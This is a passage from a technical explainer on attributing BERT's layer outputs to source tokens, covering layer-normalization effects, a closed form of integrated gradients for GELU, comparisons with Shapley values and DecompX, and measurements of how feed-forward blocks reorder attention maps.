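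The steps, though small, vary in size between tokens. The ratio was higher at [MASK] than at other tokens, as one would expect from the training task. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the ratio was related to word frequency, as they had for the heads alone in 2020, but this relationship did not hold in the smaller BERTs. Anyone comparing names with other words should therefore check for frequency effects in the model they use, rather than assume the BERT-base pattern applies.

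### Why a contribution does not predict the effect of removal

Dividing every term by the same $s_i$ decomposes the output exactly, but removing a source would also change $s_i$. That is why removing one of two identical vectors, as in the earlier example with "Tokyo", left the normalized output unchanged.

To see how the effect depends on direction, let the target's own term be $(4, -4, 4, -4)$, which has length 8, and let the context's term have length 2. Take $\gamma$ to be all ones and leave out the biases. The ratio is then 0.2 whichever way the context's term points, but removing the context has quite different effects:

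| Context's term before normalization | Standard deviation of the sum | Length of the context's contribution | Change in the output if we remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, perpendicular to the target's own | 4.12 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, same direction | 5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$, opposite direction | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |

When the two terms are perpendicular, removing the context lowers the standard deviation only from 4.12 to 4, and the contribution predicts the effect almost perfectly. When they lie along the same line, layer normalization completely undoes the context's effect.

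In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the error in GPT-2 Small. They compared two estimates of how much each attention head directly raises or lowers the model's score for the correct next token. One kept the standard deviation in the final layer normalization fixed, and the other subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalization. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two estimates differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

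To confirm that normalization caused the difference, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without it. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one place after another, training the model briefly after each replacement. The difference fell to zero, as it must mathematically. A copy fine-tuned with normalization intact still showed a difference of 58%.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain why fixing the standard deviation often makes a component look more important than its removal would suggest. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the final normalization's scaling factor before and after we replace a head's output. If nothing else in the model reacts, the model's score for the correct token changes by

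$$\Delta \text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \text{score} + \frac{S}{S'} \, \Delta \text{direct} ,$$

where $\Delta \text{direct}$ is the change in the head's own contribution to the score, calculated with the old scaling factor. A head often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the sum, so removing it makes the sum shorter and $S'$ smaller than $S$. The first part of the formula is then positive, because normalization enlarges everything that remains.

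Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Without the head, the score changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.3$, which is about −0.006. Removing the head barely changes the score because a 2% increase in everything else makes up for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda checked the direction of this change for one head in Pythia-160M, a small model that predicts text from left to right. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the scaling factor for all of these tokens, and replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text reduced it for 91%. More generally, they estimated that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate for a removed component.

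Neither group tested BERT, and the 49% figure does not apply to its attention blocks because it concerns whole heads and the model's final scores, while our question is about one source and one layer's representation. In BERT, most sources add little to a sum that the target's own vector dominates, so removing one of them should usually change the standard deviation only slightly. This still needs testing, because the error depends on direction as well as length. The context-mixing ratio does not depend on $s_i$, so this problem affects how we interpret the ratio but not its value.

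### Scoring by distance instead of length

The three cases in the table have the same ratio because length does not measure direction. Ferrando and colleagues accept Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition but object to using length as the score, for two reasons.

On 500 samples from SST-2, randomly chosen output vectors of BERT's attention blocks had high cosine similarity, meaning that they pointed in roughly the same direction. The directions of the contribution vectors varied much more, especially in the early layers. So of two contributions of equal length, one can make up part of the output while the other points away from it.

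Second, a few elements of BERT's vectors have extremely large values. The usual length squares each element, so these outliers can dominate it. In a vector with one element of 10 and 767 elements of 0.1, the large element accounts for 93% of the squared length. If we add up absolute values instead, its share is 12%.

Their score, which is part of a method called ALTI, measures how close each contribution is to the complete output. It uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between elements:

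$$d_{i,j} = \lVert z_i - z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert_1 , \qquad \text{score}_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0, \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,j}\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0, \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,k}\right)} .$$

A source scores above zero only if its contribution is closer to the output than $\lVert z_i \rVert_1$, the distance a zero contribution would have. The scores for each target sum to one.

This does take direction into account. In the example above, the context scores 0.2 when it points in the same direction as the target's own term and zero when it points the opposite way. But it also scores zero when it is perpendicular, even though that is the only one of the three cases in which removing it changes the output. ALTI's score measures how far a source agrees with the output, not how much the output depends on it, so a source that turns the representation in a new direction can score very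 low.

The biases also affect the score, because the output $z_i$ includes $\beta$ and the term from $b_O$, which are not part of any source's contribution. A source can therefore score higher because its contribution happens to resemble these constants.

Ferrando and colleagues tested their score by deleting words. For each method, they first multiplied the maps of all layers to get one score for every input token. They then removed the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text, and recorded how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. A large drop means the method had found tokens that the model needed. They also kept only the highest-scoring tokens and removed the rest, where a small drop is better. These are the results for BERT, using ordinary straight-line distance in place of Manhattan distance so that the two methods differ only in what they measure:

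| Task | Drop after removing top tokens: distance | Same: length | Drop after keeping only top tokens: distance | Same: length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, short (SST-2) | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 0.286 | 0.148 | 0.031 | 0.115 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.212 | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | 0.374 | 0.273 | 0.088 | 0.152 |

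Distance did better in every comparison for BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa. Switching to Manhattan distance made little further difference in BERT. On SST-2, for instance, it raised the first figure from 0.300 to 0.317. It helped more for RoBERTa, with an increase from 0.203 to 0.266 on IMDB. So most of the improvement in BERT comes from comparing contributions with the output rather than from reducing the influence of outliers.

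These results all come from maps that combine every layer, so they do not show that distance is the better score within a single layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests scores layer by layer, using sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT predicts the correct form 96% of the time, so "pictures" must influence [MASK] somewhere in the model, and a good score should identify that influence.

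Attention weights did worse on this test than random scores. The lengths of the heads' contributions did considerably better. But when the scores also covered the residual connection and layer normalization, BERT appeared to barely use the decisive word. ALTI's scores for individual layers did not do well either.

The formulas suggest that this is a less serious problem for the 2021 decomposition than it appears. The residual connection changes only the target's own term, and dividing by $s_i$ scales all the terms equally, so neither can change how "pictures" compares with "Martha" or "Anne". Apart from the effects of the mean and $\gamma$, the other tokens' scores can fall only because the target's own score has risen.

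The test normalizes the scores of all the tokens in a sentence so that they sum to one. If [MASK] is included and accounts for four-fifths of the total, "pictures" can score at most one-fifth, even if it ranks above every other word. The test also uses a measure based only on ranking, but there the decisive word's score is halved if it ranks second to [MASK]. It is therefore better to leave out the target's own term when comparing sources with one another, and to use the context-mixing ratio to measure how much of its own representation the target retains.

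## Splitting the feed-forward output by source token

Decomposing the attention block gives one contribution vector $z_{i \leftarrow j}$ for each source token, plus a remainder from the biases. To find out what the feed-forward network does to the contribution of "Tokyo", we have to follow each vector through the network separately. The network's two weight matrices are linear, so they can be applied to each vector separately and the results summed, but this doesn't work for the activation function between them because it is nonlinear.

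### Why the activation is hard to split

$W_1$ is linear, so it maps a sum of vectors to the sum of the mapped vectors. If we write $p_{i \leftarrow j} = z_{i \leftarrow j} W_1$, the input to the activation function is

$$p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{i \leftarrow j} + p_{i \leftarrow b} ,$$

where $p_{i \leftarrow b}$ collects everything that comes from biases: the attention block's bias terms multiplied by $W_1$, and $b_1$ itself. In BERT-base, $p_i$ has 3,072 elements. Each of them is the total input to one hidden unit, and the activation function turns this total into the unit's output.

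The norm-based analyses of 2020 and 2021 stopped before the feed-forward network because its output can't be split by applying the activation function to each token's input separately. Suppose the activation is ReLU, "Tokyo" supplies 3 to a hidden unit, and the other tokens together supply −1. The total is 2, so the output is 2. Applying ReLU to the two inputs separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

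We therefore need a rule for dividing the output of 2 between an input of 3 and an input of −1. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that one number can be divided among several inputs in infinitely many ways, so requiring the shares to add up to 2 is not enough.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a rule called integrated gradients. We first choose a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any information, and then move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. At every point on the line, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. Adding up these changes along the line gives each input's share. For a function $F$ with input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the share of input $j$ is

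$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt .$$

The shares add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = F(x) - F(x') .$$

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. As we move along the line, the output changes at the rate $\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\, \partial F / \partial x_j$, and integrating this rate gives the total change.

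Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, identify the rule as the Aumann-Shapley method from 1974, which economists use to divide a shared cost among the people who cause it.

Researchers usually apply integrated gradients to a whole model, to see which words led to a prediction. In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues instead applied the method to one hidden unit at a time. The inputs are the amounts that the $n$ tokens and the biases supply to that unit, and the function adds them up and applies the activation $g$:

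$$G(x_1, \dots, x_n, x_b) = g(x_1 + \dots + x_n + x_b) .$$

The baseline sets all these amounts to zero. Since $\mathrm{GELU}(0) = 0$, the output at the baseline is also zero, so by completeness the shares add up to the unit's whole output.

Dividing all 3,072 hidden units this way gives each source a vector of 3,072 shares. $W_2$ maps this vector back to 768 numbers, and the length of the result is the source's score after the feed-forward network. The example sentence has nine targets, so each layer requires 27,648 divisions, each among nine tokens and the bias.

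### A closed form

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integrals numerically because they did not think the closed-form approach of their earlier papers could handle the activation function. But the integral has a simple exact solution for a function of a sum.

Let $S$ be the total input to the unit. Increasing any of the inputs by a small amount increases $S$ by that amount, so the gradient is $g'(S)$ for all of them. On the line from zero to the actual inputs, the total at point $t$ is $tS$. The share of input $j$ is therefore

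$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\, dt = x_j \, \frac{g(S) - g(0)}{S} = x_j \, \frac{g(S)}{S} .$$

The last step uses $g(0) = 0$. If $S$ is exactly zero, the factor is $g'(0)$ instead.

Every input is multiplied by the same factor, $g(S)/S$. For GELU, which is $S\,\Phi(S)$, the factor is $\Phi(S)$, the normal distribution function at $S$. It is close to 1 when the total $S$ is large and positive, one half when $S$ is zero, and close to 0 when $S$ is large and negative. For ReLU, the factor is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative. In the earlier example, the total is 2, so "Tokyo" gets 3 and the other tokens get −1.

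Earlier work contains the same result in a more general form. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that, for ReLU and tanh, $g(S)/S$ is the average slope of the activation between 0 and $S$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include proportionality among the conditions that characterize integrated gradients. It requires each input's share to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method in a broad class that meets this condition and four others, including completeness.

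Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify proportionality with an investment example. If the return depends only on the total invested, each investor should receive a payout proportional to their contribution. They concede that this may seem less natural for machine learning, where a model's inputs can be very different kinds of thing. But it suits a hidden unit well, because the unit's inputs are all numbers that the network adds together before applying the activation function. The comparison is weaker when some inputs are negative, as they often are in a hidden unit.

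With the closed form, we can write the contribution of source $j$ to the output of the feed-forward network in one line:

$$f_{i \leftarrow j} = \bigl( z_{i \leftarrow j} W_1 \odot \Phi(p_i) \bigr)\, W_2 ,$$

where $\Phi$ applies to each element of $p_i$ separately. For a given target, the factors $\Phi(p_i)$ are the same for every source, so all the sources go through the same linear map. If "Tokyo" and "capital" contribute vectors to [MASK] that point in exactly the same direction, the network cannot change the balance between them.

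Within a single hidden unit, the activation scales every source by the same factor, so the balance between sources doesn't change. It can change the balance between their whole vectors only because the factor differs between units and some sources contribute more than others to units with high factors. The weight matrices can also shift the balance, since they stretch some directions more than others. Because $\Phi$ is always between 0 and 1, GELU can only shorten a source's vector of hidden inputs, so if a contribution leaves the network longer than it entered, $W_1$ and $W_2$ lengthened it.

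### A worked example

Suppose there are two hidden units, two sources and no biases. Source A supplies 0.5 to the first unit and −3 to the second, and source B supplies 1.5 and 2. The totals are 2 and −1, so the factors are $\Phi(2) = 0.977$ and $\Phi(-1) = 0.159$.

| | Before GELU | Length | After GELU | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source A | (0.5, −3) | 3.04 | (0.49, −0.48) | 0.68 |
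| Source B | (1.5, 2) | 2.50 | (1.47, 0.32) | 1.50 |
| Total | (2, −1) | | (1.95, −0.16) | |

A's vector is longer than B's before the activation, but B's is more than twice as long as A's afterwards. The second unit's low factor removes most of A's vector, while nearly all of B's contribution to the first unit remains.

We should not compare the lengths yet, because $W_2$ still has to recombine the units. If $W_2$ multiplied the second unit's output by 10 and left the first unchanged, the lengths would become 4.79 for A and 3.49 for B, making A's longer again. A small share in a hidden unit can have a large effect on the output if $W_2$ has large weights for that unit.

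A source that pushes a unit's total below zero suppresses what the other sources supply, and integrated gradients reflect little of this effect. In the second unit, for example, the total without A would be 2 instead of −1, and the output would be 1.95 instead of −0.16. A lowers the output by 2.11, but its share is only −0.48. With ReLU, integrated gradients reflect none of the effect. In the earlier case where "Tokyo" supplies 1 and the rest −3, both shares are zero, although the unit would have output 1 without the rest.

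### Shapley values as an alternative

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, also satisfies completeness. It starts with all inputs at zero and switches them on one at a time, crediting each input with the resulting change in output. That change depends on which inputs are already on, so the rule averages it over every possible order.

For ReLU with inputs 3 and −1, there are two orders:

| Order | Credit for 3 | Credit for −1 |
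| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 first | 3 | −1 |
| −1 first | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The Shapley shares are 2.5 and −0.5, while integrated gradients give 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, so we can't use completeness to decide which is right. The results differ because integrated gradients increase all the inputs together from zero to their actual values, while the Shapley value averages over paths that change one input at a time.

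The Shapley value accounts for suppression more than integrated gradients do. When "Tokyo" supplies 1 and the rest −3, the Shapley value gives "Tokyo" 0.5 and the rest −0.5, while integrated gradients give both zero. In the worked example, the vectors for A and B have lengths 1.15 and 1.75 under the Shapley value and 0.68 and 1.50 under integrated gradients, so B still overtakes A, but by a smaller margin.

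Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two rules on BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT. They computed Shapley values exactly and with two methods that sample the possible combinations of inputs. For a 15-token text, all three methods took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took less than one second. Fifteen inputs can be switched on or off in 32,768 combinations, and the calculation has to be repeated for every hidden unit, target and layer.

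They then ran both rules on ten film-review sentences of at most 15 tokens and measured how much each part of the feed-forward block changes the ranking of the cells in the attention map. The results were similar, so they concluded that the choice of rule probably does not affect their findings much. This is reassuring about averages over whole maps, but the test was small, used a very small model, and does not show that the rules agree about particular pairs of tokens. For findings about one kind of pair, such as names, it would be worth repeating the comparison on those pairs, at least in short sentences.

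### DecompX uses the same formula

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) traces each token's contribution through all the layers of BERT to its final prediction. At each activation function, it replaces the curve with a straight line through the origin and the point $(S, g(S))$, and multiplies every source's input by the line's slope, $g(S)/S$. This is exactly the closed form of integrated gradients.

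Given the same inputs to a hidden unit, the two methods produce the same shares, apart from small errors in the numerical integration, so there is no difference between their treatments of the activation to investigate. The papers, however, describe the formula very differently. Modarressi and colleagues call their line an approximation. Kobayashi and colleagues call it a "coarse linear approximation", say their own decomposition involves no approximation, and leave the effect of the difference to future work.

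The line would be a poor approximation to GELU at other inputs, but the method uses it only at $S$, where the line and the curve meet. Modarressi and colleagues also assume that the activation function never decreases as its input grows. GELU does decrease over part of its negative range, which they disregard because the values there are small. The derivation above shows that this assumption is unnecessary. Integrated gradients are exact only in the sense that the shares add up to the output, which is also true of Shapley values, even though they give different shares.

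Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from a model's prediction, also gives the same formula. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method passes a unit's score unchanged through the activation function and then divides the score among the unit's inputs in proportion to their size. If the unit's score is its output $g(S)$, an input $x_j$ receives $x_j\, g(S)/S$.

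Because these other methods use the same formula, tests of them also provide evidence about Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition. Modarressi and colleagues added the formula to an older method that had left out the feed-forward network. They masked the tokens with the highest scores and recorded how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. Including the network increased the average drop from 0.307 to 0.326 for film reviews (SST-2) and from 0.498 to 0.533 for sentence pairs (MultiNLI), with smaller increases on two other datasets. The formula therefore adds some useful information, but not much in this setting.

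Arras and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation on sentences where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In BERT-base, the two highest-scoring tokens included the verb's subject in 69% of the sentences the model got right, compared with 8% for random scores. Like the norm-based analysis, this version holds attention weights and standard deviations fixed. A variant that also divides the score among the queries and keys behind the attention weights reached 78%.

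Both tests score the input tokens for the whole model, so they provide little evidence about how accurate the formula is within a single layer. Their results also depend on how each method treats everything other than the activation function.

### What to do with the biases

The remaining difference between DecompX and the 2023 decomposition is how they handle biases. Kobayashi and colleagues treat the biases as one additional input to each hidden unit, with its own share that they leave out of the attention map. DecompX can either drop the biases, in which case the contributions no longer add up to the model's output, or divide each bias vector among the tokens. A token receives a larger part of the bias if its contribution has a larger absolute dot product with the bias vector.

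We could also keep the biases in the baseline and increase only the tokens' inputs from zero. If the bias contributes $x_b$, the factor becomes $(g(S) - g(x_b))/(S - x_b)$, and $g(x_b)$ is not assigned to any token. Ancona and colleagues give a factor of this form for DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's value with its value at a baseline input.

These choices can produce very different contributions. Suppose source A supplies 2 to a hidden unit, source B supplies 1, and the bias supplies −4. The total is −1, so GELU outputs −0.159.

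| Treatment of the bias | Share of A | Share of B | Belongs to no token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input, as in the 2023 decomposition | 0.317 | 0.159 | −0.635 |
| Divided among the tokens, as in DecompX | −0.106 | −0.053 | 0 |
| Switched on at the baseline | −0.106 | −0.053 | −0.0001 |

Each row adds up to −0.159, and A's share is always twice B's, but the shares in the top row are three times as large as those in the other rows and have the opposite sign. Across many units, such differences can change the length and direction of a source's vector after $W_2$, so they could change which source ranks highest.

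Keeping the biases separate is reasonable because no token supplies them, but the leftover term still depends on the tokens. The bias input to a unit is multiplied by the same factor $\Phi(S)$ as the other inputs, and $S$ varies with the tokens. The attention map omits this term, and so leaves out some of the tokens' effect on the output.

Omitting the biases changed the results of DecompX's masking tests only slightly, but it gave special tokens such as [SEP] disproportionately high scores. Both findings concern scores for the whole model, and Kobayashi and colleagues report only one treatment of the biases for single layers. Researchers could easily also compute the maps with the biases switched on at the baseline and check whether a result still holds.

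The value bias from the attention heads also needs consistent treatment. The 2020 analysis included it in each source's value vector, while the 2023 formulas group it with the output bias $b_O$. Scores from the two papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even for the attention heads alone.

### Computing cost

Kobayashi and colleagues report that their analysis takes longer for longer texts, and that the running time rises more steeply in larger models. They conclude that it would require a lot of computation for language models with billions of parameters, and that reducing this computation is an important task for future work.

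The closed form avoids part of this computation. Numerical integration evaluates the gradient at a series of points for every hidden unit, while the closed form needs only $\Phi(S)$, which the model already computes whenever it applies GELU. The published running times cover the whole analysis, so they do not show how much time this would save.

Normally, a layer sends one vector per token through the feed-forward network. The decomposition must send one for every pair of target and source tokens, plus one per target for the biases. For a passage of 128 tokens, that makes 16,512 vectors instead of 128. In BERT-base, their hidden values total about 50 million numbers per layer, although a program can save memory by processing a few targets at a time.

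### Completing the feed-forward block

After the feed-forward network, the second residual connection adds back $z_i$, the output of the attention block. Unlike the vector at the first residual connection, $z_i$ already contains contributions from many tokens, so each source gets its own part back:

$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = f_{i \leftarrow j} + z_{i \leftarrow j} .$$

We can split the second layer normalization in the same way as the first, using its own learned vector $\gamma_2$:

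$$y_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{r_{i \leftarrow j} - m(r_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(f_i + z_i)} \odot \gamma_2 .$$

Together with the terms from the biases, these vectors add up to the layer's output $y_i$.

The appendix of Kobayashi and colleagues' paper gives a different formula for the second residual connection. It adds $z_{i \leftarrow i}$ only to the target's own term. The resulting terms cannot add up to the output, because they leave out the other tokens' parts of $z_i$. This looks like a slip carried over from the first residual connection, where the added vector belongs to the target alone. Modarressi and colleagues add each source's part, as in the formula above.

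We can't infer from the misprint what the program behind the published results does. Anyone who repeats the analysis should check that the contributions and bias terms add up to the model's actual output after every component. Adding back only the target's own part would understate what the other tokens contribute to the block's output.

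## Comparing maps to find what each component changes

Every source has a contribution vector after each component, so we can compute an attention map before and after a component and compare the two. *Feed-Forward Blocks Control Contextualization in Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) does this for each part of the feed-forward block. The "Tokyo" example comes from the same paper, which was later retitled.

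### Four maps and a rank correlation

The scope of a map is the set of components, counted from the start of the layer, that the map takes into account. Four scopes are enough to study the feed-forward block:

| Scope | Score in cell $(i, j)$ |
| --- | --- |
| Attention block | $\lVert z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ |
| The same, plus the feed-forward network | $\lVert f_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ |
| The same, plus the second residual connection | $\lVert r_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ |
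| The whole layer, including the second normalization | $\lVert y_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ |

To compare two maps of the same text, Kobayashi and colleagues flatten each one into a list of $N = n^2$ numbers and compute Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the lists. The contextualization change is $1 - \rho$. They calculate it separately for every layer and every text, then average over the texts. If no two cells in a map are equal,

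$$1 - \rho = \frac{6 \sum_c d_c^2}{N(N^2 - 1)} ,$$

where $d_c$ is the number of places that cell $c$ moves in the ranking. The change is 0 if the two maps put their cells in the same order and about 1 if the two orders are unrelated.

Here is an invented map for a text of three tokens, before some component acts:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
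| Target 2 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Target 3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

Suppose the component raises source 2's contribution to target 3 from 0.3 to 2.5 and doesn't change the other cells. This cell moves up five ranks, and the five cells it passes each move down one. The squared rank changes add up to $25 + 5 = 30$, so the contextualization change is $6 \times 30 / (9 \times 80) = 0.25$.

Suppose instead that the component raises source 1's contribution to target 3 from 2.0 to 5.5. The contribution nearly triples, but the measured change is zero because the measure depends only on the cells' rank order, and no cell changes rank. It would also be zero if the component made every contribution ten times as large.

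It is also sensitive to small contributions. Raising the 0.3 to 0.95 gives a change of 0.05, which is more than the change from raising 2.0 to 5.5. Real maps contain many cells with small values. A passage of 128 tokens has 16,384 cells, and only 128 of them hold a token's contribution to itself, which is usually the largest in its row. Reordering thousands of tiny contributions can therefore produce a high score even if the main sources keep their ranks.

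Flattening the map also makes the ranking compare cells from different rows, so a component can change the ranking by rescaling one target's contributions relative to another's. If we divide the third row of the example by 5, the sources of target 3 stay in the same order, but the contextualization change is 0.20. Layer normalization divides each target's contributions by a different standard deviation, so some of its measured effect may come from this rescaling. Computing the correlation within each row and averaging over the rows would remove the effect of rescaling.

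### Results in BERT and GPT-2

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the change in 11 masked models. Six were BERT models of different sizes, from BERT-tiny to BERT-large, three were copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and two were RoBERTa models. They also measured it in two models that predict text from left to right, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. They used the 992 Wikipedia passages from their 2020 study and 872 sentences from film reviews (SST-2). For the masked models, they replaced 12% of the tokens with [MASK], the same share as in BERT's training.

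These are the results for BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages:

| Component | Average change over the 12 layers | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Second residual connection | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Second layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

The feed-forward network changes the map most in layer 3 and in layers 9 to 11. The change is 0.60 in layer 10 and 0.50 in layer 11, together over 40% of the total. The other ten layers average about 0.14. Layer normalization also has its largest effects in layers 10 and 11, and the two patterns are related.

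For comparison, the first layer normalization changes the map by 0.09 on average, so the feed-forward network reorders the contributions more than twice as much. Analyses that stop at the attention block leave out this reordering. But switching from attention weights to the lengths of the heads' contributions changes the map by 0.52, so the choice of score can matter more than whether the map includes the feed-forward network.

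The other models gave similar results, as did the film reviews. The copies of BERT-base make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one training run. In the masked models, the feed-forward network and layer normalization generally had larger effects in the middle and late layers, whereas in GPT-2 and OPT-125M the feed-forward network had larger effects in the early layers.

For GPT-2, the averages are 0.15 for the feed-forward network and 0.38 for layer normalization. The 0.38 is not directly comparable with BERT's 0.27 because the two models apply layer normalization at different points.

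### The residual connection dilutes the network's effect

Large changes at individual components do not necessarily add up to a large change over the whole block. Kobayashi and colleagues compared each later map with the map from just before the feed-forward network and found that the second residual connection moved the map back towards its earlier state in every layer of BERT-base.

This is because the residual connection adds back $z_i$, the vector from before the network, and $z_i$ is usually longer than the network's output. In more than half of the layers, it is over twice as long.

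For example, suppose "capital" contributes $(4, 0)$ to [MASK] after the attention block and "Tokyo" contributes $(0, 2)$. The feed-forward network turns these into $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$, so "Tokyo" now has the longer contribution. The residual connection adds the earlier vectors back, giving $(4.5, 0)$ and $(0, 3.5)$, so the contribution of "capital" is longer again. The network has raised the contribution of "Tokyo" from half the length of that of "capital" to more than three-quarters, but a measure based on ranks shows no change over the two steps.

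### Layer normalization shrinks the largest elements

Layers 10 and 11 are exceptions, because their feed-forward networks produce outputs longer than the vectors that the residual connection adds back. The residual connection therefore can't do much to restore the earlier map, and the second layer normalization does most of the restoring instead.

Kobayashi and colleagues traced this to a few of the 768 elements. The network's output has extremely large values in these elements, so they can dominate the lengths that serve as scores. The layer normalization's learned vector $\gamma$ has unusually small values in the same elements, so it shrinks them. The other elements then count for more, and the map looks much like it did before the network.

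To test this explanation, they removed the 1% of dimensions with the smallest values of $\gamma$, which is seven dimensions in BERT-base, and computed the network's effect again:

| | Change with all dimensions | Change without the seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 10 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Layer 11 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Average over all layers | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Most of the network's measured effect on the map therefore depends on less than 1% of the dimensions. Layers 10 and 11 account for about two-thirds of the drop in the average. The remaining 0.09 is about equal to the effect of the first layer normalization.

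Kobayashi and colleagues describe this as cancellation and suggest that the layer may be doing redundant work. But in BERT, other components use the network's output only after the residual connection and layer normalization have acted on it. The trained model may therefore store a moderate value as a large one that $\gamma$ then shrinks. If so, the high scores in layers 10 and 11 reflect an intermediate step inside the block, and the map after the second normalization better shows what the block passes on.

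The large values could still matter because they raise the standard deviation by which layer normalization divides the whole vector. This shrinks all the other elements without changing the order of the sources within a row. Removing the seven dimensions when calculating lengths tests whether they determine the map, but not whether the model depends on them.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker in RoBERTa. For the layers where the feed-forward network changes the map most, Kobayashi and colleagues correlated $\gamma$ with the network's average absolute output in each dimension. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, ranged from −0.38 to −0.93 in BERT-large and from −0.48 to −0.74 in the three retrained copies of BERT-base. It was only −0.02 to −0.28 in RoBERTa-large and 0.01 to −0.14 in RoBERTa-base.

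The rank correlations in RoBERTa were stronger, at −0.46 to −0.56 for the large model. The range given for the base model is 0.80 to −0.94, but the first number is probably missing a minus sign, since Kobayashi and colleagues describe the whole range as a strong version of the same relationship. If so, RoBERTa's layer normalization also tends to give smaller weights to dimensions with larger outputs, but not in proportion to their size. That fits the idea of shrinkage, but it doesn't show that a few extreme dimensions are responsible, as in BERT-base. Kobayashi and colleagues report the removal test for BERT-base and GPT-2, and running it on RoBERTa would help settle the question.

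### The two layer normalizations offset each other

The second normalization also reverses some of what the first one does. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, found this a year before their work on DecompX. They computed maps for BERT models fine-tuned on three classification tasks, combined the maps across layers, and compared the resulting score for each input token with a measure of importance based on gradients. They did this for several scopes, none of which split the feed-forward network's output by source. These are the average rank correlations with the gradient-based scores:

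| Components in the map | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and first residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus second residual and normalization | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding only the first normalization made the scores useless, and adding the second made them useful again. Modarressi and colleagues concluded that the two normalizations improve the analysis only when a map includes both. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but the gap is very large and appears in all three tasks.

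The drop is large even though the first normalization changes the map of a single layer by only 0.09. Modarressi and colleagues combined the maps of 12 layers, where small distortions can build up, and they used only the scores for [CLS], while the contextualization change covers every target. Their comparison shows that a small change in an average layer can have a large effect on a result that spans the whole model.

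Kobayashi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal within single layers. They compared the map for the heads and first residual connection with the map for the whole layer, and the rank correlation, averaged over layers, was 0.99. The four components that only the whole-layer map includes change the map by 0.09, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.27 when measured one at a time, but by only 0.01 together.

The conclusion therefore depends on the starting point. If we start from the output of the attention block, as the four scopes do, part of the second normalization's effect is to undo the first normalization, which is not part of the feed-forward block. So not all of the 0.27 is a response to the feed-forward network.

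A component can also have real effects on particular pairs despite a correlation of 0.99, because large changes to a few dozen of a map's 16,384 cells may have little effect on the average. The result shows that the later components preserve the general order of contributions, but it doesn't rule out that they consistently strengthen the link between, say, two parts of a name.

### Checking the formula for the second residual connection

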